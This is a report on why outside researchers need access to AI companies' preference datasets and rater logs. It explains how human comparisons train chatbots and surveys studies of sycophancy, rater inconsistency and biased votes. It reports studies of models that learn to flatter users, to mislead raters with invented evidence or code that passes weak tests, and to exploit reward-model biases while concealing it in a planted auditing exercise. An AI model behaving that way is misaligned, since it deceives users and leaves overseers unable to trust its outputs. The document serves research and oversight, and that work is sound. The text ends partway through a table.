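# External researcher access to the preference data and rater logs of AI companies

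## What preference datasets and rater logs contain, and who can see them now

Companies that build AI chatbots train them partly on human judgements. A person reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one, and the company records the choice. A large collection of these records is called a preference dataset. It influences what a chatbot says, how long its answers are, when it refuses and how confident it sounds. The people who compare the answers are called raters, annotators or labellers, and they are usually paid.

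External access would let researchers with no tie to the company examine its preference data and rater logs. Most importantly, they could measure the approved-but-wrong rate, which is the share of preferred or accepted answers that a slower, better-equipped check finds to be wrong. Outsiders can rarely measure this rate on the data behind a commercial chatbot because the companies that train the models keep nearly all of those data private. No legislature has written a law specifically for this kind of data.

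### From a comparison to a trained chatbot

A chatbot runs on a large language model, which is first trained to predict the next words in a huge amount of text. This makes it fluent but not helpful or careful, so the developer adjusts it afterwards. The dominant method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides it into four steps. First, raters rank several answers from the model. Second, where more than one rater judged the same answers, the developer merges their rankings, for instance by majority. Third, the developer trains a second program, the reward model, to give any answer a score that reflects the rankings. Finally, the developer adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score higher with the reward model, which is now used in place of the raters.

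The reward model usually rests on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two answers to the same prompt. The probability that a rater prefers A to B is then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the gap is 1 and the formula gives 0.73, meaning about 73 raters in 100 should pick A. Equal scores give 0.5, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. In training, the developer starts with the raters' choices and looks for scores that would have predicted them. If seven raters in ten chose A, the best-fitting gap is the natural logarithm of 7/3, or about 0.85.

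The probability that a rater prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores, so adding 100 to both doesn't change it. A high score therefore means only that an answer rates above the alternatives for the same prompt, not that it is true.

Suppose seven raters in ten prefer a wrong answer to a right one. A reward model that fits their choices perfectly will score the wrong answer 0.85 higher, and training will push the chatbot towards similar answers even when the system works as designed. Raters may lack the time or knowledge to check a claim, but they can see an answer's length, layout and tone at a glance. *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook on RLHF, lists several known biases: the opening of an answer can sway the whole verdict, and raters tend to favour long answers, certain kinds of formatting and agreement with views the user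 has already stated. The chapter adds that the chosen answer is often better than the alternative without being correct. If both answers are wrong, a conscientious rater will still pick one, and experiments on misled raters have examined how training can make the problem worse.

Some developers skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the comparisons. Coyne describes one such method, direct preference optimisation, as increasingly popular. When developers do this, outside researchers have no separate reward model to examine, so the comparisons matter more to them.

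### One record and the layers around it

The entry below is invented, but its fields are based on the kinds of information that developers and vendors collect. The question has a definite answer, which is that boiling water does not remove nitrate but concentrates it, because some of the water evaporates.

| Field | Invented entry | Use to a researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | "Our well water is high in nitrate. If I boil it, can I use it for the baby's bottle?" | Shows the subject and the stakes |
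| Author of the prompt | The rater | Shows whether raters judged replies to their own questions |
| Answer A | Five friendly, well-organised paragraphs: boil for ten minutes to remove germs and nitrate | Can be checked for truth |
| Answer B | Two sentences: boiling concentrates nitrate, so use bottled water | Shows whether a correct answer was on offer |
| Model version | The same test version for both answers | Ties the record to a particular chatbot |
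| Choice | 2 on a five-point scale: A better than B | Gives the strength of the preference |
| Stated reason | "A is more complete and more reassuring" | Shows what won the rater over |
| Rater number | 0417, a pseudonym | Links this choice to the rater's other choices |
| Time spent | 70 seconds | Suggests how much checking was possible |
| Edits | None | Shows any change of mind |
| Second rater | Preferred B | Reveals disagreement |
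| Quality check | Rater passed a hidden test question that morning | Shows why the vendor trusted the rater |
| Outcome | Accepted: A chosen, B rejected | Shows what entered training |

The comparison data include the prompt, the answers, the rater's choice and the stated reason. The rater log records how the rater reached that judgement and what happened to it afterwards. With only the prompt, the answers and the choice, a researcher could tell that the rater chose a wrong answer. The log would also show that the rater had a little over a minute, and that a colleague disagreed but this did not change the result.

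Several of these fields matter for more than bookkeeping. A record of who wrote the prompt is useful because people may reward a model for agreeing with them. Lambert, crediting the AI researcher John Schulman, reports that it is an open question whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the answers. The model version matters because developers want comparisons of answers from the model they are currently training, or a closely related one, and a dataset from last year contains answers from last year's models.

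The rejected answers deserve as much attention as the chosen one, because a rater can choose only from the answers shown. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) sampled sets of four answers to everyday questions from 21 language models and looked for the range of values that people in five countries hold. In 60 to 80 per cent of cases, none of the four answers leaned towards traditional values, or towards an emphasis on economic and physical security. The study did not measure factual errors, but the same limit applies to facts, because a rater cannot choose a correct answer if the model produced none.

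The individual records are accompanied by rater instructions, including guidelines, worked examples, scoring criteria and later corrections, which determine what a rater's choice means. Coyne distinguishes raters who extend the designers' own judgement to new cases, raters who provide evidence about some fact, and raters who have authority, as representatives of the public, to decide how a system should behave. A prompt such as "Which best fits company policy?" calls for the designers' judgement, while "Given what you know, do you think that this model output is true?" calls for evidence. A rater who approves a wrong answer to the policy question may have correctly followed a bad instruction, but one who approves it under the truth question has made a mistake. Without the instructions, a researcher can count wrong approvals but cannot tell whether the rater or the designers were at fault.

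Quality filtering comes next and can hide errors as well as remove them. One common test compares a rater's choices with "gold" answers from the designers, and another measures how well raters agree. Both tests catch careless work, but they can also exclude the one rater who spotted the false claim about nitrate if the designers or the other raters missed it. Coyne finds that developers' technical reports often justify such design decisions only partly or not at all.

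Only the final training set survives, and it is the least detailed layer. In early work on Anthropic's Claude, for example, developers recorded preferences on an eight-point scale, then reduced them to "chosen" and "rejected" before training the reward model. This removes any record of how hesitant raters were or how strongly they felt, so a researcher who receives only the training set lacks the most informative parts of the data.

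### Who holds the records, and what a contract looks like

Developers can employ raters directly, but many buy comparisons from a vendor, a company that recruits and manages raters. Lambert, who commissioned human data while at the AI company Hugging Face, says the buyer and vendor sign a contract and then agree on detailed written instructions that cover priorities and corner cases. He calls these instructions "normally never seen outside the lab" in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture that accompanies the book.

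Lambert's example of a smaller contract costs about $500,000 and runs for six weeks, with a delivery every week. The buyer uses the first weeks to settle what it wants, and can expect to discard more of these early batches than of later ones. By the fourth or fifth week the data should be visibly improving the model. Other contracts are much larger and vary widely. Developers need to book raters for mathematics and programming weeks ahead, and a developer that isn't ready when its slot arrives may end up paying for comparisons of answers from a model it has little confidence in. Lambert thinks it likely that developers spend millions of dollars on data they never use in a final model. He also reports that some vendors delivered what they had promised only after the customer threatened legal or financial action.

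Researchers who request only "the training data" would miss the discarded batches, which show how the instructions changed and which kinds of judgement the buyer refused to accept. Meta collected data for Llama 2 in 14 stages, so even the accepted data for one model may consist of many sets, each made with a different version of the model and perhaps under different instructions.

Which company holds which layer is partly inference. The developer probably has the prompts, the answers, the choices as delivered and the final training set. Both companies probably have the instructions, because they negotiated them. The vendor is more likely to hold the raters' identities, times and test results, and the work it rejected before delivery. Where a vendor hires through a subcontractor, the subcontractor may hold the names and pay records, which protects raters from identification but makes the log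 harder to assemble. The contract determines who may share any of this material, and Lambert notes that the default terms often prohibit open release.

Companies also collect preferences from ordinary users. Chatbots sometimes show them two answers and ask which is better, or offer a thumbs-up button. Lambert says it depends on the product whether these votes train future models or only help compare existing ones. Users don't work from detailed instructions as paid raters do, so their votes are a poor substitute for paid raters' records when a researcher wants to know why people approved something.

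### Comparisons without people

A growing share of comparisons involves no human choice. A developer can ask a language model, called an AI grader, which of two answers is better. The developer can also give the grader a rubric, which is a list of criteria with points attached. A rubric for the nitrate question might award most of its points for warning against boiling. Alternatively, the developer can write a program to check the answers. In mathematics, a solution with the right result is labeled "chosen" and one with a wrong result "rejected". Lambert gives the example of a request for a poem in which every sentence starts with the letter g, which a few lines of code can check.

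The exact balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, according to Lambert's book, which is current to 2026. He says many teams new to RLHF use no human data, relying instead on AI feedback or ready-made reward models, because human comparisons are expensive and hard to manage. The remaining human effort has partly moved to writing prompts and to tasks at the limit of what models can do. Businesses still pay for human comparisons. Arena, a company known for public side-by-side votes on chatbots, reached annualised revenue of about $100 million in 2026, roughly eight months after it began selling such tests to businesses. That revenue comes from evaluating models, so it doesn't show how much human judgement goes into training them.

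The replacement is easiest to justify where code can verify an answer, and Lambert reports that automatic pairs can work better than judgements of quality in such narrow areas. Poems and matters of tone have no right answer to check. The well-water question falls in between because it has a right answer, but one that a short script cannot find. An approved-but-wrong rate would be most informative for such questions about health, law, money and history, where the developer must still rely on human or AI judgement.

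AI graders also make mistakes. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to judge which of two answers better expressed a given value. On answers that people had already labelled, it was right 80 to 91 per cent of the time, depending on the language and the value. On a separate set of 120 hand-labelled comparisons, it was right 85.8 per cent of the time for one pair of opposed values and 78.3 per cent for another. These figures don't carry over to judgements of fact, but they show that a grader's error rate can be measured only by comparing its judgements with human labels.

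For an AI grader, the records worth seeing also include the name and version of the model, the exact instructions or rubric, the raw scores, any written reasoning, and the human comparisons against which the developer tested the grader. For an automatic check, they include the code. Every row in the dataset needs a label showing whether a person, a model or a program made the choice, because a researcher could otherwise mistake automated choices for human ones.

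### What outsiders can see today

According to Lambert's book, as of 2026 no open model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) comes with its full human preference data and the methods used to collect them. In his lecture, he says "very few" do. On training data in general, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that none of sixteen notable open releases includes the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires.

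In Lambert's view, the closest thing to an exception is the HelpSteer series, which the chip company NVIDIA used to train its open Nemotron models. He describes HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3-Preference as the largest recent releases of human preference data made for models. They are valuable because the public can examine both the human choices and the models trained on them, though the releases don't include the full data and methods.

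Meta's Community Alignment dataset is larger and includes more information about the people involved. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Meta hired the raters through a data-labelling platform and paid them between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on education and country. In conversations of two to four turns, they chose the answer they preferred from a set of four. Meta supplied some of the opening prompts and the raters wrote the rest. All the raters went through a training phase and attention tests. They wrote explanations for 44 per cent of the comparisons, and people audited these explanations.

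The set is unusually useful because it shows disagreement among raters before any averaging and groups comparisons by rater. At least ten raters judged each of its 2,582 prompts, and the median rater made 67 comparisons. Anthropic's older HH dataset contains 169,352 comparisons from 115 raters but does not group them by rater. PRISM, another open set, does group them, and has 27,172 comparisons from 1,500 people.

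Researchers still can't use Community Alignment to measure how often people approved a commercial chatbot's false answers. Zhang and colleagues built the dataset as a research resource for studying differences in values, and they deliberately made its answers more varied than a model's usual output. If researchers measured how often people approved false answers in this dataset, the result would apply only to the dataset itself.

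Rater instructions are scarcer than comparisons. In 2022, OpenAI published one of the first public examples, the full instructions for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. According to Lambert's lecture, the company later deleted the document, and he recovered a copy and put it online.

The best industry-wide source is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which university researchers score AI companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), covers 13 companies and their main models as of May 2025. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) still treated it as the current edition in October 2026. Two indicators directly concern raters. One covers whether a developer discloses the instructions it gives for its five largest sources of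 new human-made data, and the other covers whether it discloses how the workers are paid, where they are and what protections they have. Both belong to a group of twelve indicators on data acquisition, and Wan and colleagues published each company's percentage for that group. The last two columns below are calculated from those percentages.

| Company | Data acquisition score | Indicators met, of 12 | Points for instructions and labour practices |
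|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 100% | 12 | Both |
| AI21 Labs | 92% | 11 | At least one |
| Writer | 58% | 7 | Total does not settle it |
| Google | 33% | 4 | Total does not settle it |
| Meta | 33% | 4 | Total does not settle it |
| Anthropic | 25% | 3 | Total does not settle it |
| Alibaba | 17% | 2 | Total does not settle it |
| Amazon | 17% | 2 | Total does not settle it |
| DeepSeek | 17% | 2 | Total does not settle it |
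| OpenAI | 8% | 1 | At most one |
| Midjourney | 0% | 0 | Neither |
| Mistral | 0% | 0 | Neither |
| xAI | 0% | 0 | Neither |

A point in the last column is only weak evidence that anyone can read the instructions. Under the 2025 rules, a company can earn a point by explaining that it lacks the information and naming the party that has it. It can generally also earn one by making clear that a contract forbids disclosure.

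In *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), three of ten developers earned credit for disclosing their instructions for creating data, and two for disclosing wages. The average score on data labour rose from 17 to 50 per cent the next year, but *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) attributes much of the rise to companies that used no outside data labour. Of the developers that disclosed using outside workers, only Stability AI disclosed what it paid them. The average total across all 100 indicators then fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Stricter tests may explain part of that fall, since 55 of the indicators were new. The share of approached companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74 per cent in 2024 to 30 per cent in 2025, according to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

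Another indicator measures whether a third party has direct access to the data used to build the model, which is the closest to the access a researcher would need. Of the 13 companies, only IBM and possibly Writer met it. It belongs to a group of five indicators, of which IBM met all five and Writer met two. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta each met only the one for disclosing the size of the data, and the other eight companies met none.

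## What outsiders have learned from comparison data

Outside researchers have worked mainly with a few open collections: Anthropic's HH dataset, the public votes on Arena, PRISM and Meta's Community Alignment. They have learned a good deal about what raters reward but much less about how often raters reward mistakes, partly because measuring that requires the correct answers as well as the raters' choices.

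### Agreement with the user

Much of this work concerns sycophancy, the tendency of a chatbot to agree with or flatter the person using it. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues described each pair of answers in the helpfulness part of HH by 23 features, including whether an answer matched the user's beliefs. They then fitted a logistic regression, which predicts the rater's choice from a weighted combination of the features. On pairs held back from the fitting, it predicted the choice correctly 71.3 per cent of the time, against about 72 per cent for a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features.

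That weight on agreeing with the user doesn't distinguish users who are right, whom a good answer should agree with, from users who are wrong. Sharma and colleagues tested the problem more directly by comparing correct answers with convincingly written sycophantic ones. Both people and reward models preferred the sycophantic answer in what the paper calls a non-negligible fraction of cases. However, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) point out in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that the human part of that work used a prompt that explicitly told the model to deceive. The result therefore shows that people can fall for such answers, but not how often ordinary training data contain them.

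Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated deserved from undeserved agreement. They sampled up to 50,000 records from each of three datasets and kept those in which the user made a claim. A language model labelled each claim, for instance as valid, invalid, unsupported or contested, and rated each answer on a seven-point scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The margin in the table is the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable. The last column is calculated from their figures.

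| Dataset | Comparisons | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Margin | More agreeable, ignoring ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 18,060 | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | 59% |
| Arena | 12,759 | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 32,891 | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | 52% |

Raters have a weak preference for agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that this preference is often strongest where agreement is appropriate. When the user had made a valid factual claim, the margin was 14.5 points in HH and 14.2 in Arena. They conclude that it is too broad to say that raters like flattery and so teach chatbots to flatter. In earlier work that they summarise, Cheng and colleagues also found more social sycophancy in preferred answers across four datasets, though the differences were small.

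The Arena figures are less reassuring than the average. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, Arena voters favoured the more validating answer by 23.4 points, compared with 3.4 in HH, while Community Alignment raters slightly favoured the less validating one. The Arena margin also roughly doubled, from 7.8 points for low-stakes claims to 16.3 for high-stakes ones, while the HH margin fell from 12.5 to 2.9. A chatbot trained on Arena votes would therefore learn something rather different from one trained on HH, and outsiders can't tell which a chatbot learned unless they know which dataset its developer used.

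Community Alignment's good showing warrants some caution. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did the work at Meta, which made the dataset, although they have published their code. Nearly 70 per cent of the dataset's comparisons were ties, so raters seldom had a more agreeable answer to prefer. The labels also come from an AI grader, which matched the human majority on 275 of 299 examples and expert verdicts on 92.9 per cent of a further 99. That is good agreement, but an error rate of seven or eight per cent is large compared with a margin of 1.5 points. Two other graders did, however, produce results in the same direction.

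### Which stage of training is to blame

Even a clear preference for agreement in the comparison data wouldn't prove that the data made the chatbot sycophantic. Before using comparisons, a developer usually puts the model through supervised fine-tuning, which trains it to imitate example answers. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy after each training stage in three families of open models whose developers publish the model from every stage and nearly all the training data.

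One of their three tests measures how often the model drops a correct answer for an incorrect one under pressure. The model answers a mathematical or medical question, and the tester then pushes back.

| Model | After pre-training | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
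| Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |

Preference training lowered the rate in two of the three families. Across all three tests it raised sycophancy in four cases out of nine, by 4.2 percentage points on average. After supervised fine-tuning, and before any training on comparisons, the models already scored at least 92 per cent as high on sycophancy as they did after preference training. Yang and colleagues also looked for the pattern of internal activity that goes with sycophantic answers and scored the training datasets against it. In every family the four highest-scoring datasets were example answers for supervised fine-tuning, which they treat as suggestive rather than as proof of a cause.

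These are small models, and none of them is a leading commercial chatbot. Without the same materials, outsiders can't test whether a large developer's private comparisons do more or less harm. The study shows why researchers need both the models and the comparison data. With only the finished model, Yang and colleagues could have measured how sycophantic it was but not where the sycophancy came from. They might have blamed raters for a habit the model already had if they had seen only the comparison data.

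Comparisons can still teach sycophancy, possibly without any obviously bad records. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), researchers used direct preference optimisation to train a model on random subsets of one open preference dataset. Sycophancy grew with the number of comparisons. It took at least 75,000 to reach the level that the full dataset produced, but the researchers could have discarded over 70 per cent of the set without reducing sycophancy. If that holds elsewhere, inspectors will not find a small batch of records responsible for the sycophancy, and developers that delete the worst examples may see no improvement.

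When an AI grader replaces the rater, the grader's instructions can also push a model towards sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a grader favour sycophantic answers, and trained a small model under rubrics that either emphasised or suppressed them. After 1,000 steps, the models trained to emphasise these values agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often. The effect is modest, and randomly chosen values raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others. Placing a matching profile of the user just before the question had a larger effect, raising inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points across 14 models. Because this effect arises after training, access to preference data would not reveal it.

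### Preferences nobody had listed

Sharma and colleagues had to choose their 23 features in advance, but in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) used a program to find features. They turned each answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers that summarises its meaning, and subtracted one embedding from the other in each pair. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that breaks such lists into reusable parts, to express each difference using about four out of 32 features. They used a language model to describe each feature in words, based on pairs in which it was strong, and kept only descriptions that predicted the feature on other pairs. Finally, they estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred when length stayed the same.

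They ran this on seven datasets. Some of what they found is familiar, such as the liking for lists and headings. Other results depend heavily on who was judging:

| Dataset | Feature of an answer | Change in chance of winning, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| HH | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
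| HH | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Is optimistic and leaves out criticism | +12 |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 |

The HH result on uncertainty matters most for wrong answers. Raters may have had a reasonable preference for help over evasion, but a reward model learns only that hedged answers lose. Movva and colleagues warn that a chatbot trained on such data may learn to avoid all expressions of doubt, including honest ones. This can happen even if raters never approved a false statement.

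The method also picks up patterns that look like raters' values but aren't. In Community Alignment, answers that stressed environmental sustainability were 34 points less likely to win, although three quarters of the raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues read the records and found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question. They needed the prompts and the raters' backgrounds to work that out, because the choices alone suggested that raters disliked sustainability.

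On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect prediction, the features scored 0.672 on average at predicting raters' choices, and a specially trained reward model scored 0.766. The features therefore achieved about two thirds of the reward model's improvement over guesswork. The team also compared the features with 5,000 written explanations from Community Alignment raters, which the program had not been given. At least one of the four active features matched the rater's explanation in 60.4 per cent of cases, against 33.3 per cent for features picked at random from the inactive ones.

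Because Arena's votes are public, the team could also examine a commercial ranking. They had noticed that voters often chose an answer that complied with a toxic request over one that properly refused it. Reversing up to 1,000 such votes before training a reward model raised the model's accuracy on a safety test from 8.9 to 46.2 per cent (guessing would give 25) without harming its other scores. Applying the same correction to the ranking moved 16 of 30 models by at least 50 points on Arena's rating scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and passed Gemini 1.5 Pro, while Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell five places. The corrected ranking isn't neutral, because it assumes that refusing was right, but it shows how much a leaderboard can depend on a kind of vote that its readers never see.

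The method has a serious gap when used to estimate an approved-but-wrong rate. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and programming, because embeddings are unlikely to capture whether an answer is true. Their results are also correlations, so a feature may predict a rater's choice without causing it. An inspector could use the program to find that raters choose confident answers more often, but someone would still have to check whether those answers were right.

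### Raters who contradict themselves

All of these studies treat a choice as evidence of what the rater thought. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) doubt that it always is. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer questions they have no opinion about, and that many give a different answer when asked again. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in PRISM and in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100.

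Outside researchers found 683 cases in the PRISM dataset in which one rater had scored two nearly identical exchanges. In a fifth of these cases, the scores differed by 15 points or more out of 100. One rater gave the same greeting scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In the PluriHarms dataset, another rater gave 100 to a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version of it. About 29 per cent of the ratings on pairs of prompts with the same meaning differed by more than 15 points, but this figure is rough because only seven pairs in that dataset were similar enough to compare.

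Ghafouri and colleagues found that raters' mistakes in PluriHarms didn't look random. Random mistakes would do little damage, because they tend to cancel when a developer combines many ratings. The more consistent half of raters judged prompts 13.2 points more harmful than the less consistent half did. Filtering out the highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6 per cent of prompts.

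That figure concerns harm ratings of prompts and is not an error rate for comparisons between answers. It also doesn't establish that the filtered verdicts are better. A rater who gives everything 100 is perfectly consistent, and raters near the top of the scale have less room to vary, which might explain part of the link between consistency and severity. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is an open question whether filtering would improve a reward model.

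The result does show that a decision about which raters to keep can change the label on a large share of the data. An outsider can examine such a decision only with records that link each judgement to a rater and include some repeated items. Ghafouri and colleagues chose these two datasets because the more widely used ones lack repeats. Screening raters by background would not have been a substitute for repeated items, because demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency.

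### Raters misled by the model

Wen and colleagues ran the experiment that comes closest to counting the mistakes that raters approve. They measured how well people could judge a small model's answers, trained the model further with RLHF, and measured again. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice; in the other, it wrote a program. Both tasks had an answer key. Three to five people with no time limit had settled the answer to each question, and the programming problems had an average of 34 tests each that a correct program must pass.

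The researchers recruited 35 people through the freelancing site Upwork for the question task, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and gave them three minutes per answer. For the programming task, ten students of computing or electronics had ten minutes per program and could run it. In each task, the raters judged the model's answers to 250 sampled questions from before and after training, without knowing which version had produced them. They earned more for correct verdicts.

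Wen and colleagues designed the training signal to resemble ordinary human feedback. For the question task, they tried one reward model based on people's judgements of similar arguments and another based on Arena votes. For the programming task, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests, because raters in a pilot had written only two or three simple tests.

| Task and training signal | Rise in approval, in points | Raters' error rate before and after | Share of wrong answers approved, before and after |
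|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The model's answers were barely more correct after training, but raters approved of them more often. The last column covers only questions that both versions got wrong, so a change in difficulty can't explain the higher approval. The raters didn't put in less effort either. They used the full three minutes in both conditions, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's work. On the question task, the trained model invented more plausible evidence and contradicted itself less. On the programming task, it wrote tangled code that was hard to read but passed the raters' simple tests.

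Given the 58.5 per cent error rate, merging several raters' verdicts by majority, as developers often do for quality control, could increase errors. Coyne considers the practice defensible for questions of fact, on the classical argument that a group of independent judges outperforms its members, but that argument requires each judge to be right more often than wrong. If five raters each had a 58.5 per cent chance of error, made their errors independently and faced equally hard questions, their majority would be wrong about 66 per cent of the time, and adding raters would increase both agreement and error.

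Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later tried to build on the experiment and found serious faults in it, which they describe in ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* Their trained models gave the same letter, always A or always B, for about 98 per cent of questions. They traced this to the code, which cut each passage so short that, for some 86 to 88 per cent of questions, the model lacked the information it needed to answer. The code also left the passage out of the reward model's input entirely. Since the model usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognise it, the model could learn little except how to sound persuasive.

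Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with Arena-based rewards, gave both models the full passage and switched to a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen as reward rose. When they shortened the passages again and kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern did not return.

Wen and colleagues replied in a section of *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a longer version of the critique. They say truncation is common in popular training software and many companies lack the computing power to avoid it. They also say they withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to read a long source. The second point is somewhat persuasive, since the rater who approved the well-water answer in 70 seconds probably hadn't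 read a source either. But the original paper mentioned neither choice and presented the set-up as standard practice.

The critique weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF produces misleading models by default. It doesn't undo the finding that people approved more of that model's wrong answers, which Chandna and colleagues did not retest. It also bears less on the programming task. About a third of those problem descriptions were cut short too, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if the missing text explained most of the effect there, and they did not re-run that task.

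The dispute is a good argument for access. The suspicion arose from a behaviour test, the run of identical letters, but finding the cause required the code and the training inputs. Peer reviewers had accepted the paper without noticing the problem. Chandna and colleagues also say that models in production systems have in fact learned to mislead people, through training on feedback from users rather than from paid raters. Outsiders cannot investigate those cases in the same way, because the companies keep the votes and the training code private.

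### Audits with a planted flaw

Another way to find out what inspectors can detect is to give them a model with a known fault. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) summarises an exercise of this kind that Anthropic researchers held in 2025. Four teams investigated a model trained to exploit the systematic biases of reward models and to conceal that it was doing so. This behaviour is an extreme version of what poor comparison data might produce. Sheshadri and colleagues rebuilt the model and released it with its datasets, so other researchers can now try their methods on it.

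The exercise is useful because the organisers know the right answer and can tell whether a team has found it. But four teams are too few to give a reliable success rate, since each team's result shifts the rate by 25 percentage points, and teams differ in skill as well as in what they can see. The teams are also looking for a definite, planted objective, while the faults in a commercial chatbot may have no single cause.

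Wen and colleagues offer some evidence that detection methods don't transfer from planted faults to accidental ones. They tested a technique that uses a model's internal activity to spot bad programs. It had scored 99.3 per cent on programs from a model with a deliberately planted flaw, where guessing scores 50, but did little better than guessing on programs from their own RLHF-trained model. Their training set-up had faults, so this isn't a clean test, but it is a reason not to assume that a method that succeeds in an auditing game will work elsewhere.

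### Getting from these methods to a rate

Of all these designs, Wen and colleagues' is the one to adapt for a production model, because it compares hurried verdicts with a slower and better check. Their headline figure is not yet the approved-but-wrong rate, though. They report how many wrong answers raters approved, whereas the approved-but-wrong rate is how many approved answers were wrong. To get from one to the other, an inspector also needs to know how often the model is wrong. If w is the share of all answers that are wrong, f the share of wrong answers that raters approve, and t the share of right answers that they approve, then

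Approved-but-wrong rate = f × w / (f × w + t × (1 − w))

The share of approved answers that are wrong depends on how often the model is wrong, as well as on how gullible the raters are. In a hypothetical case, raters approve 70 per cent of wrong answers and 80 per cent of right ones. If half the model's answers are wrong, the raters approve 35 wrong and 40 right answers out of every 100, so 47 per cent of approved answers are wrong. If only a tenth are wrong, the same raters approve 7 wrong and 72 right answers, and the share falls to 9 per cent. A laboratory study of rater gullibility therefore can't supply this share for a commercial model, whose answers and questions are different.

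With the developer's records, an inspector could directly measure how often preferred answers are wrong by having experts check a sample of them, with sources and enough time. The experts should also check the rejected answers to see whether the rater passed over a correct answer or the model offered none, since these two problems call for different remedies.

The other methods could help in smaller ways. An AI grader like the one Bhattacharjee and colleagues built could screen many records for doubtful claims, if people measured its errors on the same material. Researchers could use the automatic features to decide which kinds of answer to examine more closely, and repeated items in the rater log would show whether a wrong choice was a one-time slip or a settled belief.

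None of the studies described here used a commercial developer's own rater logs to measure how often raters approved a wrong answer. The closest data any of them used was HH, where a researcher can check whether a chosen answer was wrong but not whether the same rater chose wrongly again.

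## Deciding which records to ask for and how many

A researcher who wants a developer's own records should settle on a question first, because the question determines which fields to request and how many comparisons are enough. Most useful studies need only a tiny part of what a developer holds. Asking for everything gives the company more reasons to refuse, though it is simpler, and regulators who handle requests under the EU's Digital Services Act must consider whether the data are necessary for the research and proportionate to it.

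### Four questions and the data behind them

| Question | Least data that answers it | What is missing if the company supplies only aggregates |
|---|---|---|
| Are raters approving wrong answers? | A random sample of comparisons, each with the prompt, every answer shown and the choice | Whether the chosen answers were true, since agreement rates and quality scores don't measure this |
| Do the instructions reward style over truth? | Every dated version of the instructions, with scoring criteria, worked examples and corrections, plus some comparisons made under each | The examples and corrections, which may have taught raters something different from the stated priorities |
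| Does time pressure raise errors? | A random sample of comparisons with the time spent, the time limit or pay rule, the subject and a pseudonymous rater number | The link between the time spent on a judgement and whether that judgement was right |
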